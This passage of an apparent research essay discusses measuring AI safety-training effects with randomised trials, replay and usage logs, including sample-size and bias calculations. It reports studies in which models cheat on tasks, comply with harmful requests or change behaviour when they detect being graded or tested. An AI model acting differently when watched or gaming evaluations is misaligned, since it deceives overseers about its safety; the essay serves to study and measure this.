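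Knowing that it is being graded can also trigger misbehaviour that a model learned in training. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that rewarded cheating. The model behaved no worse than the normal version on ordinary requests, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But it would help when the prompt said that its work would be graded and a grader was visible.

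These results may all depend on what the model thinks the grader wants. A model has reason to be cautious if it expects a reward for caution, but to ignore a warning if it expects a reward for finishing the task. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* supports this explanation with results from Qwen3-32B. The model complied with harmful requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described them as tests of its ability to follow instructions than when it described them as tests of its boundaries. As in the warnings study, though, the model came up with these descriptions itself, so the wording of each request could have influenced both the description and the response.

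How a test is framed can also change how much safer one model appears than another. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable on a task that tempts models to cheat. In half of the comparison, an added line told the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
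|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |
| Improvement from 5.1 to 5.2 | 23 points | 46 points |

The newer version looks better whether or not the prompt announces the test, but its improvement is twice as large when the prompt does. A developer who ran only the announced test would overestimate the improvement in the unannounced one. peralice spent only a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative. peralice also chose the line announcing the test because it had produced the most telling change in earlier tests. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a separate programming task that was not designed to catch cheating.

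The same design would work for safety training. Researchers would run a model with and without the training, both with and without signs of a test, and check whether the training's effect τ stays the same. If the effect were much larger when the test was obvious, the training would have partly taught the model how to behave in tests. Replayed conversations could serve as the less obvious version, since Williams and colleagues found that models judge them to be tests about as rarely as they judge real use to be a test.

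### A trial alongside real traffic

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab combined a randomised trial with an analysis of real traffic to study the emotional use of ChatGPT. They used automated classifiers to look for emotional cues in more than 3 million conversations, and surveyed more than 4,000 users. In the trial, close to 1,000 people used ChatGPT for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to type or speak to it, and to have a particular kind of conversation.

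In both parts, people who used ChatGPT very heavily reported more signs of dependence on it. This is only a correlation, even in the trial, because the trial did not randomise how much people used ChatGPT. People already prone to dependence may use it more, which would produce the same pattern in the trial and in ordinary traffic. The trial did randomise whether people used text or voice, but the results were mixed and varied with people's emotional state at the start and the time they spent using ChatGPT.

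Agreement between two correlations doesn't show that an analysis of logs can reproduce an experiment's result. That would require estimating the effect of voice from ordinary users' choices and comparing it with the trial's estimate. The two studies also don't provide an estimate of the effect of safety training, because the outcome was users' wellbeing and everyone in the trial used models that had already had that training.

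## What each kind of evidence costs, and how to combine them

Usage logs take little effort to collect because companies usually store them anyway, but grading them takes work and comparisons between models may be confounded. Replay also requires running a second model and, for agents, building simulated tools. Randomly assigning models to real users removes the confounding, but it takes time, disrupts their work, and may expose some of them to a less safe model.

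### Time, money and disruption

A randomised trial overrides people's choice of model. If a business has built software around how one model behaves, the software may work badly when its requests are randomly sent to another. Jin and Syrgkanis say this kind of disruption is why such experiments stay small.

The most detailed public figures on time and money come from a trial of how much AI helps people with a task. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 beginners to do laboratory work with language models or with the internet alone. METR (2026) published one organiser's lessons from the trial. The trial lasted eight weeks, cost $1.9 million (about $12,400 per participant) and took a four-person team more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. AI companies typically have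 only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

The organiser considers skilled staff harder to find than money, and notes that two leading biology benchmarks cost about $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Most of the trial's costs were fixed, so testing another model with the same participants would have added little to the total cost.

Even at that price, the trial could detect only large effects. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the group with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). With about 76 people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 21 percentage points on a task like this one.

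Randomising traffic in an existing product should cost much less per person, since the company already has the users and needs no laboratory, but some other difficulties remain. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run studies of AI's effect on human performance. One described a model that began refusing more requests after an update, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. In a trial of safety training, such an update would change the behaviour under study. It would bias the result if it reached one group first, and even if it reached both at once, the comparison would be fair but would cover a product that changed during the trial.

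People can also undermine a trial by deciding what to include in it. METR (2026) randomised whether programmers could use AI on each task. Among programmers who had taken part in an earlier study, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). But some programmers stayed out of the study, or left out work they expected AI to speed up, so the true saving was probably larger. In a progress report, METR (2026) now calls the method unreliable. A safety trial would have the same problem if customers whose agents handle payments opted out, because it would provide little evidence about some of the riskiest work.

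### How many cases a trial needs

Suppose a developer wants to know whether extra training has halved a kind of misbehaviour that occurs in 35 of every 100,000 replies, roughly the rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4. The number of replies needed from each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two misbehaviour rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a test at the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With p₁ = 0.00035 and p₂ = 0.000175, n is about 134,000.

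Most of those replies are harmless. The test depends almost entirely on the incidents, and the developer would expect about 47 from the old version and 23 or 24 from the new one. If the incident rate fell from 5% to 2.5% instead, about 900 replies from each version would be enough.

These figures assume that replies are independent. If the developer assigns whole accounts, with ten replies per account and a correlation of 0.05 between replies from the same account, the requirement rises by 45% to about 194,000 replies from each version.

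Replay needs fewer conversations because both versions answer the same messages. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, about 71,000 conversations are enough, with both versions answering each one. Nobody outside the company has to see the replies.

### Exposing people to a less safe model

In the example above, the old version would cause about 24 more incidents than the new one would have caused in the same conversations. For rare misbehaviour, the expected number of extra incidents in a trial of this power is approximately

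7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)

The number of extra incidents a trial causes depends on the ratio of the misbehaviour rates in its two arms, not on how rare the misbehaviour is. Trials that look for smaller improvements cause more harm. Detecting a tenfold reduction takes about 10 extra incidents, a halving about 24, and a reduction of one-fifth about 71.

Whether 24 incidents are acceptable depends on how much harm each one does. A model that falsely implies it searched the web usually does little harm, but even one incident may be too many if an agent deletes a company's records.

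A live trial is easiest to defend when the less safe version is already in use, because the trial only delays the improvement for people assigned to keep it. A trial is also easier to defend when the developer doesn't know which version is safer, a state doctors call equipoise. New safety training can create this uncertainty because it may reduce one kind of misbehaviour and increase another.

Neither argument justifies giving the public a version with no safety training. The developer would have good reason to expect it to cause more harm, and users' consent would not be enough, because an agent can also harm people who never consented, such as the owner of a website it attacks.

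It also matters whether the company can undo its decision. According to the organiser's post from METR, operating at a somewhat higher risk for a few months between trials may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the company can still tighten its safeguards. That argument fails for a release that nobody can take back, so a trial of a hosted model, which the company can withdraw within minutes, is easier to justify than one that hands out a model's parameters.

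Several designs reduce the exposure, though each gives up some information:

- **Staged rollout in random order.** A company that can't upgrade everyone at once can let chance decide who gets the new version first. One of the researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed considers phased rollouts an underused and fairly cheap opportunity. If the company instead starts with its most trusted customers, the comparison is confounded.
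- **Hidden replies.** The less safe version answers real messages, but users see only the other version's reply. This is replay in real time, and it can't show how users would have reacted.
- **A short trial with a stopping rule.** The company decides in advance how many incidents will end the trial. Users may not have time to discover what the model will do, however. In the biology trial, 40% of participants never uploaded an image to the AI, although doing so might have helped them.
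- **Limits on what can go wrong.** The company restricts the trial to tasks it can reverse and keeps its filters running. The filters then hide some of the misbehaviour that the trial is meant to count.

### When a small experiment beats a large log

Statisticians often judge an estimate by its expected squared error:

expected squared error = bias² + variance

A method's bias is the difference between its average estimate over many repetitions and the true value. Its variance measures how much the estimates would differ between repetitions. Randomisation removes the bias due to confounding, but estimates from a small experiment still have a large variance. Estimates from a huge observational log have almost no variance, but adding more data does not reduce their bias.

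Suppose the true misbehaviour rate is 2%, and an experiment tests a model on 1,000 randomly chosen cases. The standard error of the estimated rate is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000), or 0.44 percentage points. An estimate from a log that is biased by more than 0.44 points therefore has a larger expected squared error than the experiment's estimate, however many sessions the log contains.

| Randomised cases | Largest bias at which an unlimited log is still at least as accurate |
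|---|---|
| 100 | 1.40 points |
| 1,000 | 0.44 points |
| 10,000 | 0.14 points |
| 100,000 | 0.04 points |

Biases of this size can easily arise. In the earlier example of models S and B, B's raw rate was 0.58%, but its rate at an equal mix of chat and agent tasks was 2.1%. The raw rate was therefore about 1.5 points too low, so even 100 randomised cases would have given a slightly more accurate estimate than the raw log.

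Researchers can also take a weighted average of the two estimates. If the experiment's variance is v, the log's bias is b, and the log's variance is negligible, the best weight for the log is v / (v + b²). With a bias of 0.44 points, each source gets half the weight, and the typical error falls from 0.44 to 0.31 points. With a bias of one point, the log gets 16% of the weight, and the typical error is 0.40 points.

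Nobody knows the bias, b. The difference between the two estimates gives some indication of it, but is no more precise than the experiment. An experiment with 1,000 cases can't reliably distinguish a bias of 0.44 points from no bias.

### When a biased log is good enough

A developer choosing between two versions may not need an accurate estimate of the difference. Suppose version A misbehaves in 2% of cases and version B in 3%. A trial with 1,000 cases of each has a standard error of 0.70 points for the difference, and about an 8% chance of pointing to the wrong version. Suppose also that a very large log overstates the difference as 3 points instead of 1. Its squared error is about eight times the trial's, but it leads to the right choice every time.

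Fernández-Loría and Provost (2025), in *Observational vs. Experimental Data When Making Automated Decisions Using Machine Learning*, develop this argument for decisions about who should receive a treatment, such as an advert or a special offer. These decisions depend on whether the effect on each person exceeds a threshold, or on who would benefit most. Confounded data can lead to good decisions if the bias pushes estimates in the right direction, or if a larger dataset reduces random error enough to outweigh the harm from confounding. The researchers tested the idea on 7,700 datasets from a causal inference competition and concluded that an experiment is not always the better option, even when confounding is substantial, and that any improvement from an experiment may not justify its cost.

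An AI company could use the same reasoning to decide which of an agent's tasks should need human approval. Suppose approval would prevent misbehaviour in 4% of payment tasks and 2% of browsing tasks, but estimates from biased logs are 9% and 5%. If the company can require approval for only one kind of task, it will correctly choose payments using the logs. But if it requires approval wherever that would prevent misbehaviour in more than 3% of tasks, it will wrongly include browsing.

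Deciding whether a model is safe enough to release is also a threshold decision. A log can support that decision if its bias is small compared with the distance to the threshold, or if the company knows that the bias makes the model look worse than it is. Bias can also reverse a ranking. If the bias in the first example were 2 points in the other direction, the log would show B ahead by one point, and a larger log would make the developer more confident in the wrong choice.

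Fernández-Loría and Provost describe conditions under which confounding preserves the ranking. They also offer checks, which they call heuristic, for researchers who have no experiment. With some experimental data, researchers can compare the decisions each source of data leads to, and plot how much the decisions improve as the experiment grows.

### Combining logs, an experiment and a simulator

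Jin and Syrgkanis divide the evaluation of a model into finding out what it would write and finding out how the people who receive that text would score it. A simulator can do the first by running the model on stored inputs. A small randomised experiment can do the second, because users' preferences do not affect which model's replies they score.

Their theorem states that the simulator and the experiment are together enough to work out a model's average score. For input x and model *a*, that score is

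q(x, a) = E[r*(x, M)]

where M is a reply that the simulator draws from model *a*, and r*(x, m) is the average score in the experiment for reply m to input x. Averaging q over all inputs gives the model's overall score. Few replies occur twice, so in practice researchers fit a statistical model to predict r*. The logs play no part in the theorem, but they can make that prediction more precise.

The theorem rests on five assumptions:

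1. Chance assigns the models in the experiment, regardless of who the user is or what they ask.
2. The simulator writes the same replies as the live model, with the same frequencies, and the experiment includes the kinds of reply that the simulator produces.
3. A given user would give the same reply to the same input the same score, on average, in the logs, the experiment and later use.
4. Hidden facts about the user affect the reply only through the recorded input and the choice of model.
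5. The inputs in the experiment come from the population that the conclusion is about.

Long conversations break the fourth assumption. Suppose two people send a coding assistant the same opening message and get the same faulty program. One, an experienced programmer, points out the fault, and the assistant fixes it. The other, a beginner, thanks the assistant and moves on. The assistant's later replies now differ because the users differ in skill. A simulator given only the opening message has no information about that skill, so it can't reproduce the difference.

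Measuring misbehaviour doesn't always require a randomised experiment. If a fixed grader reads only the input and the reply, hidden facts about the user can't change the score, so it is enough to replay the inputs and grade the replies. An experiment is important when the outcome depends on the user, such as whether medical advice led someone to stop taking a drug, or whether the user had approved an action outside the log.

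The theorem also covers only models that took part in the experiment. To use it to evaluate a version without safety training, a company would have to show some users that version's replies. The method exposes fewer people but does not remove the ethical problem.

Jin and Syrgkanis used news summaries to test ways of combining logs with experiments. Each of 20 systems summarised the same 48 difficult articles once, and a language model scored the summaries for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness. They then built artificial logs, in which invented types of user tended to choose particular systems, and artificial experiments, in which systems were assigned at random.

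Each method had to pick the best system for articles it had not seen. The table gives the average regret, which is how far the chosen system's score fell below the best available score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Logged cases | Randomised cases | Experiment alone | Logs alone | Best method using logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.0170 | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.0121 | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |
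| 20,000 | 20 | 0.0140 | 0.0123 | 0.0120 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.0118 | 0.0123 | 0.0120 |

A log of 2,000 cases was more useful than 20 randomised cases but slightly less useful than 200. Making the log ten times larger barely changed the regret. This fits the break-even calculation, in which a modest experiment is more useful than a log of any size once the log's bias is large enough.

The differences are small, however, and some are probably due to chance. The experiment-only method does not use the logs, so its regret with 20 randomised cases should not depend on the number of logged cases, yet it was 0.0170 in one set of runs and 0.0140 in the other. Each run tested the methods on only about ten articles, and the table averages 30 runs.

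All the outcomes measured quality, not safety, and the researchers chose how strongly users' preferences affected the logs, so real confounding could be stronger or weaker. In a variation closer to safety grading, they changed the score to reward little except near-perfect summaries. Regret rose for every method, and using the experiment alone did best on average, with regret of 0.038 compared with 0.042 for a method that pooled both sources. Misbehaviour is also usually a yes-or-no outcome, so this variation may be a better guide than the main results.

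A second test, on software repairs, shows that logs help only if they record something related to the outcome that matters. One method used the logs to learn a summary of each repair from details such as its size and how closely it kept to the reported problem. The method did well when the score depended on those details but badly when it depended on whether the repair worked. Similarly, logged user ratings may add little to a study of deception if users rarely notice when a model deceives them.

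### Reusing a trial after an update

By the time a trial lasting months ends, the model it tested may no longer be on the market. Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, ask what an old trial can still show about an updated model. Their main example is a trial of software that warns doctors when a patient may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The trial randomly assigns hospitals to different versions of the software or to none.

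An updated version will often make the same decision about a patient as a version in the trial, and the trial's outcomes are then informative about the update. Doctors may trust a more accurate system more, so Chen and Oberst assume that better accuracy never leads to a worse outcome for the same alert, and that it makes no difference when there is no alert. If the update raises an alert for a kind of patient who never triggered one in the trial, the method allows for every possible outcome, from the worst to the best. It therefore gives a range for the update's effect.

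Trials that include several versions narrow this range, because an update is then more likely to agree with at least one of them. They also let researchers test the assumptions. If two versions make the same decision about a group of patients, but those patients do worse with the more accurate version, the assumption about accuracy is wrong.

In a simulation, Chen and Oberst compared two updates to an alert system that predicts illness. Their figures imply that the first update was 62.5% accurate and 48% of patients survived, while the second was 47.5% accurate and 71% survived. The first raised alerts for obviously ill patients, whom alerts helped little, while the second raised them for patients who stood to gain much more. A safety filter could similarly become more accurate with little benefit if it did so by blocking requests that the model would have refused anyway.

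The method suits filters because a filter either blocks or allows each request. Suppose a trial compared no filter with one that blocked 1% of requests, and an updated filter blocks those requests and another 0.5%. If users react to a block in the same way whichever filter made it, only the outcomes of the extra 0.5% of requests are uncertain, so the range for the updated filter's rate of harmful outcomes is at most half a percentage point wide.

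The method is much harder to apply to safety training, which changes the text a model writes. Two versions seldom produce the same long reply, so researchers would have to group replies, for example by treating all refusals as one output, and assume that the differences within each group don't matter. Chen and Oberst also acknowledge that their ranges are pessimistic and that the method still requires one randomised trial.

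### A design for testing logs against an experiment

For future work, Jin and Syrgkanis propose pairing real deployment logs with randomised trials in the same deployment. A company could run such a study with two checkpoints, saved copies of a model from different points in its training. The later checkpoint would have extra safety training in chat, and the study would measure whether that training reduces misbehaviour by coding agents. Both checkpoints would have to meet the company's standard for release.

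1. **Fix the question.** The estimand is the difference between the two checkpoints in the share of coding sessions with severe misbehaviour, over four weeks, among all customers who have not opted out.
2. **Freeze the product.** Both checkpoints keep the same system prompt, tools and safeguards for the whole period.
3. **Randomise part of the traffic.** Chance selects 10% of accounts and assigns half of them to each checkpoint. The other 90% choose between the checkpoints as they normally would. Assigning whole accounts prevents one person's sessions from ending up in both groups.
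4. **Record the choice.** For the other accounts, the company stores each session's complete input, who or what chose the checkpoint, and any action by a safeguard.
5. **Grade everything in the same way.** A fixed grader marks all sessions without knowing which checkpoint produced them or whether chance assigned it. People check the flagged sessions and a random sample of the others.
6. **Analyse the logs blind.** One team receives only the sessions from the 90%. It publishes its adjustment method, its negative controls and its final estimate before anyone shows it the experiment's result.
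7. **Compare the estimates.** A second team, preferably from outside the company, calculates the experimental effect and subtracts it from the estimate based on the logs.

The sixth step prevents the team analysing the logs from adjusting its method until its estimate matches the experiment's result, which researchers can do when they already know that result.

The company should also decide in advance how closely the estimates from the experiment and the logs need to match, because a small experiment is too imprecise to rule out almost any estimate from the logs. Suppose severe misbehaviour occurs in 2% of sessions with the earlier checkpoint and 1% with the later one, and the company wants to measure the bias in the logs to within 0.25 percentage points. If the logs are large enough to have negligible random error, the experiment needs about 18,000 independent sessions per checkpoint. With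 ten sessions per account and a correlation of 0.05 between sessions from the same account, it needs about 26,000 sessions, or 2,600 accounts, per checkpoint.

Most products would have too few sessions to study rare misbehaviour. With misbehaviour rates of 35 and 17.5 per 100,000, measuring the bias to within 5 per 100,000 would take about 800,000 independent sessions for each checkpoint. A first study should therefore use a fairly common kind of misbehaviour.

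The company could add a third estimate by replaying a sample of the same sessions through both checkpoints with simulated tools. If the replay matched the experiment but the adjusted logs did not, the most likely explanation would be that the adjustment had missed something about who chose which checkpoint. If the logs matched but the replay did not, the company would first check whether the simulated tools or the lack of user reactions explained the difference. A replay that matched the experiment would also give some support for replaying sessions through a checkpoint from before safety training, which the company could not responsibly give to customers.

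One study would test one adjustment method on one product, and its estimate could closely match the randomised result by luck. Gordon and colleagues used 663 advertising experiments to measure how far their methods' estimates usually were from the experimental results. An AI company could collect such comparisons more slowly by repeating the study whenever it replaces a model, using the staged rollout to supply the randomised accounts.
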